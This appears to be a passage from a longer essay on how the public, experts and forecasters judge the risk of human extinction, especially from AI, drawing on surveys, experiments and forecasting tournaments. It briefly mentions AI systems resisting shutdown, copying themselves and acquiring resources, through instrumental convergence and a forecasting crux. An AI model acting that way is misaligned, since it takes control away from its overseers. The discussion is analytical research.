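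Cremer and Kemp mainly fear that governments will use the danger of extinction to justify taking more power. In response to the nuclear threat, the United States gave the president sole authority to launch its weapons and kept a great deal secret from its citizens. They also point to Bostrom's suggestion that some future technologies might be controllable only if everyone wore a tag with cameras and microphones. They want governments to act on such proposals only after ordinary citizens have deliberated about them, for instance in assemblies, and approved them.

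Proponents of this view reject Yudkowsky's diagnosis that the public is "riddled with cognitive biases" that make it indifferent to global catastrophe. Citizens are often more cautious than their governments, about nuclear weapons for example, and they often become more concerned after discussing a subject carefully. Citizens' assemblies on climate change, for example, have recommended sweeping reforms. If this holds for existential risk in general, governments could draw on a concern that the public already has or would soon acquire.

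Shulman and Thornley can answer part of the objection. They agree that governments shouldn't impose extreme sacrifices on people today for the sake of the distant future, such as ending pensions to fund sealed underground colonies. They would limit spending to what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to give for later generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would pay for $1.65 billion of refuges where survivors could rebuild. They also say that people who care especially about the long-term future should follow this rule in private as well as in public. But a few experts would still choose the probabilities used in the analysis, which affect the result more than almost anything else.

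Cremer and Kemp's case for deliberation also has gaps. They rely on a mathematical result by Hong and Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the most able ones. But Hong and Page assume that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, and Cremer and Kemp stress how much people disagree about the future. They also argue that voters won't tolerate risks that could kill them, and cite evidence that democracies prevent famines. But voters can see a famine while it is happening and punish the government for it. The voters Healy and Malhotra studied did nothing to encourage governments to prepare for disasters that hadn't happened yet.

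A citizens' assembly might do better than an election, because its members have time to study the evidence and know that their votes count. But somebody has to choose which experts they hear, and that choice could bring back the influence of a small group. Most assemblies can only make recommendations, which go to ministers who still have to win the next election.

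## What the public already believes about extinction

Yudkowsky thinks the public worries too little about extinction, whereas Pinker thinks it is already too frightened. Both views are partly claims about what people believe now, which surveys can check, although the answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks.

### How people judge dangers they have never met

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate the riskiness of bicycles, pesticides, nuclear power and other hazards. They also asked about the qualities of each hazard, such as how new it was and whether the people exposed to it had any control. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that two clusters of qualities explained most of the pattern in the answers. The first, which he called dread, covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once.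 The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood.

Dread mattered most in the public's judgments of risk. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings matched annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, whereas experts ranked it 20th.

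Extinction would score about as high as anything could on both dread and unfamiliarity, so Slovic's work suggests that people would consider it very risky. But the availability heuristic suggests that they would overlook it, because nobody remembers an extinction of humanity. The two predictions don't fully contradict each other, since a rating of "riskiness" combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be.

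In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and two co-authors argued that fear often guides people's reactions to risk more than their considered estimates do, and that fear responds much more to vivid images than to probabilities. Coleman and colleagues point out that people usually judge a risk from experience, emotion or imagination, but extinction is abstract, vast and unprecedented. Most people may therefore feel little about it, even if they agree it would be dreadful.

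People who have never experienced a danger have to rely on films, the news and whoever they trust. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brings up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says people relate to it. But he worries most that self-driving trucks will take his job.

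Trust is a particular problem with AI because some of the warnings come from the heads of the companies that build it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in those people. Someone who distrusts them might dismiss their warnings as advertising, or might be more alarmed because they are in charge.

### Likely, bad and sixth on the list

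Coleman's team asked two groups of Americans and one group of Chinese adults about extinction. They recruited everyone through online panels, so the groups aren't representative of either country's population.

| | US, July 2022 | China, February 2023 | US, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 185 | 143 | 251 |
| Thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
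| Median estimate of its probability | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Put the probability at 1% or more | 73.5% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% | not asked |
| Required likelihood was above their own estimate | 71.4% | 64.3% | not asked |

The American median of 5% is close to the 6% that a group of experts gave in 2022. The Chinese median is higher, though the researchers had expected it to be lower. The samples are so small that this difference could be due to chance. In each group, a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the averages to between 15% and 23%.

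About two thirds of each group thought extinction would be bad. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad, and 6% to 9% said it would be good. From a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, people agreed most strongly that it would destroy all human progress, that it would break a duty to protect future generations, and that it would hurt those who died. The first two reasons go beyond the suffering of people alive at the time, which is some evidence that the public can see what would be special about losing everyone.

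In the 2022 survey, 62.7% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median respondent thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. Jones's economic case for reducing the risks of AI mostly supports spending at least 1%.

The 2024 group had to rank eight issues by how much priority society should give them. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

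An average rank of sixth is slightly misleading, because people disagreed more about extinction than about anything else on the list. If everyone had ranked the issues at random, the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) would have been about 2.3 places. It was 2.7 for extinction and between 1.4 and 2.2 for the other seven issues. Because the spread for extinction was wider than random, a fair number of people must have ranked it at or near the top, and a larger number at or near the bottom.

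Most of these answers are consistent if we consider what each question requires people to give up. When no other issue is mentioned, people can agree that extinction should be the highest priority without giving up anything, but ranking it first means putting it ahead of hospitals. The required likelihood also involves a comparison, since "the very highest priority" has to outrank something, and most people said extinction wasn't probable enough for that. Ruth, the hypothetical nurse with an estimate of 1% and a required likelihood of 20%, would not have stood out among the participants.

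Some respondents were still inconsistent. In the same sample, 62.7% called extinction prevention the highest priority and 71.4% gave numbers implying that it shouldn't be. These shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% of the sample gave both answers. Many people probably hear "very highest priority" as a strong way of saying "very important", and survey respondents in general tend to agree with statements put to them.

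Requiring a 30% likelihood of extinction before putting its prevention first is also hard to reconcile with counting lives, because at 29% the expected number of deaths would be over two billion and the person would still put something else first. Possible reasons include scope neglect and doubt about how much anyone can do. In the 2022 group, 92.4% said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction may not be worth much money, and a new hospital will certainly treat patients. Coleman and colleagues add that people may care more about relieving suffering now, though they didn't examine this closely.

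The same researchers asked the 2024 group who could meaningfully reduce the risk, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical individual citizens 3.0. A person who believes this could be quite worried and still see little point in acting personally.

### One in 20, or one in 15 million

All these percentages are much less reliable than they look. In 2022, experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, who were mostly from Britain and the United States, according to a post it wrote with Bridget Williams. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%, the same as the median among the Americans Coleman surveyed.

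The institute then asked people from the same sample in a different way. It gave them ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. Then it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

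With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A staff member at the Forecasting Research Institute wrote, in a discussion below the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, that the size of the effect had surprised them all.

Unlike the first question, the second used odds and included examples of very rare events. A reader in the same discussion suggested showing people the same examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, to find out which change mattered. Either could plausibly have a large effect. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where they range from about 5% to 95%, and they associate long odds with lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might well write "1%" on one form and "1 in a million"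 on the other, meaning the same thing by both.

Many people also find either format difficult. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites a study of Germans and Americans in which 20% couldn't say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease, and almost 30% couldn't pick the largest of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes take a larger number after "1 in" for a larger risk. Anyone who made that mistake in the institute's survey would have written a huge number when they meant that the risk was high. The same paper says percentages work badly below 1%, where they need decimals, so neither version of the question was ideal.

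Results also differ among surveys that use only percentages. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, mention an earlier survey by their organisation, Rethink Priorities, in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. That median is three times the figure that the Americans in Coleman's study gave for extinction from all causes combined.

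So these surveys can't show whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risk. Pinker could cite the 5%, and Yudkowsky the 1 in 15 million. Coleman's comparison between people's estimates and their required likelihoods is probably more reliable than either number alone, because people gave both as percentages and a distortion in one may appear in the other. But nobody seems to have asked for required likelihoods as odds. If those stayed near 30% while the estimates fell to one in millions, extinction would seem much further from being a priority than it does in Coleman's results.

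### What people name without prompting

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They didn't ask for numerical estimates or suggest any causes. They used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked its work by hand, and weighted the results to match the British population. The table shows their figures beside those from a 2023 YouGov poll, in which British people could pick up to three causes from a list.

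| Cause | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey named three causes, whereas people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked about two on average. That alone should make the figures in the second column lower, and most of them are. But AI was almost twice as common when it was on the list. (Nuclear war was also more common, but Elsey and Moss counted general mentions of war separately, and 75% of their respondents named war or weapons of some kind.) Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or may think of it but worry about sounding silly. A list solves both problems because it mentions AI and implies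 that it is a respectable answer.

A survey like this measures what comes to mind, not how probable people think it is. Someone who believes extinction is almost impossible still has three blanks to fill. But what comes to mind matters for politics. The order of the answers is roughly what one would expect if people were going by the news. Climate change had been in the news for decades, and every participant had lived through a pandemic.

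### Concern about AI in 2026

AI has been in the news a lot since then. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a few days in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, and a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

Most Americans now say they are worried when pollsters ask about human extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, published on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In another September poll, about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing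 too fast, though Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say so.

The September warnings can't be the whole explanation. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, almost a year earlier, 53% already thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm, little changed from March.

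It is easy to read too much into these figures, because a person can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very improbable. The word "threaten" also doesn't specify who or what poses the threat. When asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

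The AP-NORC poll has the same weakness as Coleman's question about extinction in isolation, because respondents didn't have to give up one goal for another. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy.

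People say they fear other global dangers besides AI. Chapman University surveyed 1,221 American adults in April 2026 for its annual list of fears, which Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* summarises. About 58% were afraid or very afraid that the United States would get involved in another world war, a fear that had risen from sixth place to second in a year. One of the researchers linked the rise to the conflict with Iran. The Bangladeshi magazine Kishor Alo reports that biological warfare also made the top ten, at 48%. The two fears about AI in the top ten were harm to politics and harm to the economy.

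Survey answers are very different when people have to bring up the subject themselves. Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and lets them answer in their own words. In July 2026, it asked 1,200 adults by telephone (Gallup, 2026). Government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration (12%), the economy in general (11%) and the cost of living (11%). The environment, including climate change, got 1%. Fewer than one person in 200 mentioned computers or technology, although people could name more than one problem.

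In September, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but in July hardly any had named technology of any kind as one of the country's main problems. The July poll came before the September warnings, so the gap may have narrowed since. The two results are compatible even if it hasn't, because Gallup asks about the country today, and someone who expects AI to become dangerous in ten years may reasonably answer "inflation". Some worries about AI could also be hidden in other categories, such as jobs, though only 1% mentioned jobs in July. Still, an issue that almost nobody mentions unprompted is not salient in the sense that matters to a politician.

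Voters' stated priorities before the November midterm elections were similar. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest. AI was an issue in some major races, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the arguments were about data centres. Priorities are similar outside the US. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries, finds that people mostly name the economy, work, governance and safety as the most important problem.

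Public concern about a risk can change very quickly after a disaster. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). By August 2026 the figure was below 1%. Nobody would survive an extinction, so a comparable jump in concern about it would have to come from a smaller catastrophe or a warning that people found as hard to ignore.

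## Whether reflective, informed and accurate people are more worried

Polls describe the public as a whole, good and poor reasoners together. If better reasoning brings more concern, as Yudkowsky expects, good reasoners should already be more worried than everyone else, whereas if Pinker is right, they should be less worried. Researchers haven't established which is true for reasoning in general, but they have studied people who stop to check their first answer, people who know a lot about AI, and people with a record of accurate forecasts.

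### Reflective people

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's thought experiment about peace and two nuclear wars into an experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% rather than Parfit's 99% so that recovery would seem plausible. Most participants gave the obvious order, and those who did then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

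With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion, so anyone who only counts deaths will choose the first. People who choose the second find extinction "uniquely bad", so they must be thinking of something besides the number of deaths, such as the loss of all later generations.

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe killed nobody but left people unable to have children. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but would have no future if everyone died. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, from samples of 1,251 British and 855 American adults.

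| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras instead of people | 44 | 35 |
| Sterility instead of death | 47 | 29 |
| Reminder about the long term | 50 | 39 |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 |

Parfit was right that most people see the first step as the greater one, at least when nobody prompts them. The zebra and sterility versions suggest that this is partly because people are thinking about the victims, though the American result for sterility could be due to chance. The reminder roughly doubled the share choosing the second step in both countries, although participants could have worked out everything in it for themselves. Many people who choose the first step have therefore probably not thought of the distant future, rather than having considered and dismissed it. But some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers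 wanted, and even with it, half the British participants and most of the Americans chose the first step.

All participants also took a cognitive reflection test. In both countries, and across all versions combined, those who scored higher were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This gives Yudkowsky some support, but the link is weak, and an apparent misprint makes it look stronger than it is.

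Schubert and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.6 for Britain and 1.2 for the United States. The odds of an answer are the number of people who give it divided by the number who don't, so a ratio of 1.6 means that the odds rise by 60% with each extra point on the test. Next to each ratio is a second number labelled "Exp(B)", 0.15 for Britain and 0.21 for the United States. "Exp(B)" is another name for an odds ratio, but an odds ratio of 0.15 would mean that reflective people were much less likely to find extinction uniquely bad, the opposite of what the researchers conclude. The second number is almost certainly the regression coefficient, which is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. If so, the American figures are consistent, because e<sup>0.21</sup> is 1.23, but the British figures aren't, because e<sup>0.15</sup> is 1.16. The British ratio of 1.6 seems to be a typing error for 1.16.

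The missing digit greatly changes the size of the effect. If the test had Frederick's three questions, the ratio applies to each correct answer, and 20% of people who get none right find extinction uniquely bad, then a ratio of 1.6 implies that 51% of people who get all three right do. A ratio of 1.16 implies 28%, and the American ratio implies 32%. In Britain, a short reminder about the future more than tripled the odds of finding extinction uniquely bad, whereas going from no correct answers to three, at a ratio of 1.16, raises them by a little over half.

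Students at the University of Oxford, who presumably do well on such tests, were not very different from the general public either. In the plain version, a third of the students did not give the expected ranking and were therefore excluded from the second question. Of the rest, 37% found extinction uniquely bad. That is 24% of all the students given this version, compared with 19% of the British public.

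People who already work on existential risk, or at least call it their most important cause, answered very differently. Of the 28 who saw the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. They were recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups, where Parfit's argument is well known, so they may have held this view before taking up the cause or learned it afterwards.

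Whether people find extinction uniquely bad depends partly on what they expect of the future, so the question has no correct answer in the way that the bat-and-ball problem, whose answer is five cents, does. In a separate American sample of 183 people, those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. A reflective person who expects later generations to be miserable has little reason to find extinction uniquely bad. People can also care about preventing extinction without finding it uniquely bad. The same 183 people gave an average of 6.0 out of 7 when asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent its own extinction. None of these questions covered how likely extinction is, so the link with reflection concerns only how bad people think it would be.

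### People who know about AI

Someone who learns more about a danger may find it more or less serious than they thought. With AI, whether informed people are more worried seems to depend on what they know and what the worry is about.

The Clearer Thinking survey that found no political divide over AI also found no link between knowledge and concern. Travis M. explains in *Study Report* that 403 people in the United States rated their own knowledge of AI and their concern about 16 possible problems. The correlation between knowledge and average concern was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. With a sample of this size, the true correlation is unlikely to be stronger than about −0.16, so knowledge probably accounts for less than 3% of the variation in concern.

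However, people are poor judges of their own knowledge. Four of the 403 respondents described themselves as world-class experts on AI, which is probably more than an online panel of that size would include. The survey was also mostly about problems much smaller than extinction, such as scams, job losses and students using AI to write essays. If learning more about AI made someone worry less about essays and more about superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything), their average level of worry could stay the same.

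In an April 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*). The results include only the 273 students who passed an attention check. The 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree than the 175 who hadn't. If there were no real difference between the two groups, a gap at least that large would appear about once in 200 surveys.

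The class may have changed students' minds, but students who already expected AI to transform the world also had a good reason to choose it. Men were somewhat more likely than women to agree, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If more men than women take AI classes, that could explain part of the gap between students who had taken one and those who hadn't. (In the Clearer Thinking survey, women were slightly more concerned than men, which also suggests that worrying about AI in general differs from giving priority to extinction.) Students who find AI interesting were probably more likely to open the survey, and a student group concerned with AI safety helped to run it.

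Professional AI researchers know far more about the technology than undergraduates do, but many don't know the arguments about extinction. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, and Häggström used it against Pinker.

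Respondents who were more familiar with the idea were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI (the correlation was −0.23). Similarly, 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about the danger may come more from not knowing this research than from disagreeing with it.

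Learning about AI safety may have made some researchers more worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about it. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are more likely than others to be Catholic, but this doesn't show that learning the definition converted them. When Field asked about ordinary technical terms from machine learning, the most concerned respondents knew them slightly less well than the others did.

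A small group of respondents may also account for much of the correlation. About 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.3 for other respondents. If they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, and familiarity varied about as much as the other answers did, this group alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2. There could then be almost no link between knowing the idea and worrying among the other respondents.

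Field did give respondents information. Each read one of four short passages (three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI), then answered the same questions again. Their opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, particularly for specialists with settled opinions, but the result doesn't support the idea that knowledge causes the concern. It is also hard to know what the 90% of people who didn't respond to Field think, because researchers who find the subject silly may have ignored the email.

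### The forecasting tournament

Superforecasters have shown that they can form beliefs that fit the evidence, at least about questions that resolve within a year or two. If their skill carries over to questions about extinction, their opinions should be a better guide than those of people who merely score well on trick questions.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. Each team summarized its members' arguments for high and low estimates.

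Good forecasts about extinction are hard to reward, because the outcome won't be known until 2100 and nobody would be left to collect a prize for predicting extinction correctly. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, the organisers instead paid participants for arguments that persuaded others, for accurate forecasts of nearer events, and for correctly guessing what others would forecast. Alexander doubts that the remaining incentives distorted the results much. If humanity survives until 2100, that will hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate.

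The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and "extinction" as a population of fewer than 5,000. The extinction standard is demanding, and forecasters who gave low estimates often pointed out how hard it would be to reach everyone in the Sahara or on remote islands. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
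|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

Superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction, and about half as worried about a catastrophe. But their 1% estimate for extinction is still worrying, since it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. It lies between the two estimates the institute got from the public, one by asking for a percentage and the other by asking for odds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that the superforecasters' and experts' numbers both seem very big. In the podcast episode *#200*, he told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of such improbable events.

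The disagreement covered several risks and was not mainly about AI. The two groups' estimates of extinction differed most for AI and least for nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was nearly the same for both risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pathogens and nuclear weapons. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried more about any one of the 16 problems tended to worry more about the others. An expert on neural networks has no special knowledge of missiles, so some of the difference probably comes from a general sense of how fragile the world is.

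The two groups also came to the tournament in different ways. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had advertised on the effective altruism movement's own forum with a notice titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which invited interested readers to begin by answering questions about their views on existential risk. About half the experts (51%) dropped out before the end, but only 19% of the superforecasters did. Forecasting tournaments are a hobby for superforecasters, but few experts on viruses would choose to spend months debating existential risk with strangers, and those who do may be unusually worried about it.

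### Why so few minds changed

Four months of argument barely changed the forecasts of either the experts (3%) or the superforecasters (0.38%). If the two groups had regarded each other as equally good judges, both should have moved towards something like 1% or 2%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organised the exercise, admit that this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing faint evidence about the future. They suggest it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades.

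The organisers point out that the participants who most strongly believed in the danger from AI gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. This resembles Kahan's account of motivated reasoning, with professional circles in place of political parties, and it may apply to the less worried side too. The participants who were best at guessing others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This gives the superforecasters less support than it seems to, because they did better at guessing mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

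A simpler explanation is that the discussions weren't very good. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the participants over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central disagreements. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants recalled hasty notes and anonymous teammates who took a week to reply.

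The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material, talked by video and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

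The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end among worried participants, and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement when 50 or 100 had not.

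The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this, but said they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If it didn't happen, the worried group would become less worried. On average, knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

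The two groups agreed about more than one would guess from these numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause a very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity. They disagreed mainly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

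The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, as Pinker does. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. No fact available by 2030 will settle which starting point is better. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be loyalty, but it could also be a sensible use of evidence, since a respected colleague who changes sides has probably learned something.

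Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group in the tournament. He normally advises people to defer to experts and good forecasters, so he responded to the results by lowering his estimate to between 20% and 25%, which was as far as he could honestly go. He noted that the experts and superforecasters had also refused to defer to one another, and said he was following their example.

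### Who was right about the near future

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public who answered the same questions. But the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

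AI was the main exception to slow change, and its rapid progress surprised nearly everyone. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
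| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, so one such result would prove little. But four results exceeded expectations, which suggests that the superforecasters were too sceptical about AI, and that the experts were too, though less so.

This doesn't show that the experts understood technology better in general. Their median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to fall to $3.50 a kilogram, but it was still $7.50. In all these cases they expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made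 their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are a reason to raise their low estimate of extinction somewhat, but not to dismiss it. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the estimate they would make if they knew that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The starting figure is lower than 0.38% because only some of them took part.) So even if they had been certain that such AI was coming, their estimate would have been well below the experts' 3%. They largely doubted that a powerful AI would kill everyone, and an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence on that question.

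The institute also found that its more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. This is the most direct test of the question so far, but it compares good forecasters only with one another. The typical member of the public in the institute's sample was less accurate than about 97% of participants, so the result doesn't show what would happen if ordinary people became much better at forecasting. The test also measured accuracy on only 38 questions, most of them about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The next large group of answers is due in 2030.

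### Low estimates and high priorities

Superforecasters thought AI was unlikely to cause human extinction, but they still wanted more done about the risk. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of each. Yet the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%).

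This makes sense if AI was receiving too little attention for its size, so that a little extra money would do more good there. The survey after the tournament had participants imagine that nobody was yet spending anything and that they had $50 billion to divide. In that case, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. All these questions concerned how to divide money among existential risks, not whether to take it from hospitals.

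The sceptics in the 2023 project took a similar view. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. If the sceptics are right about the probability, a cost-benefit analysis like Shulman and Thornley's could still justify a good deal of spending, though less than the experts' figures would.

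### Forecasts from 2026

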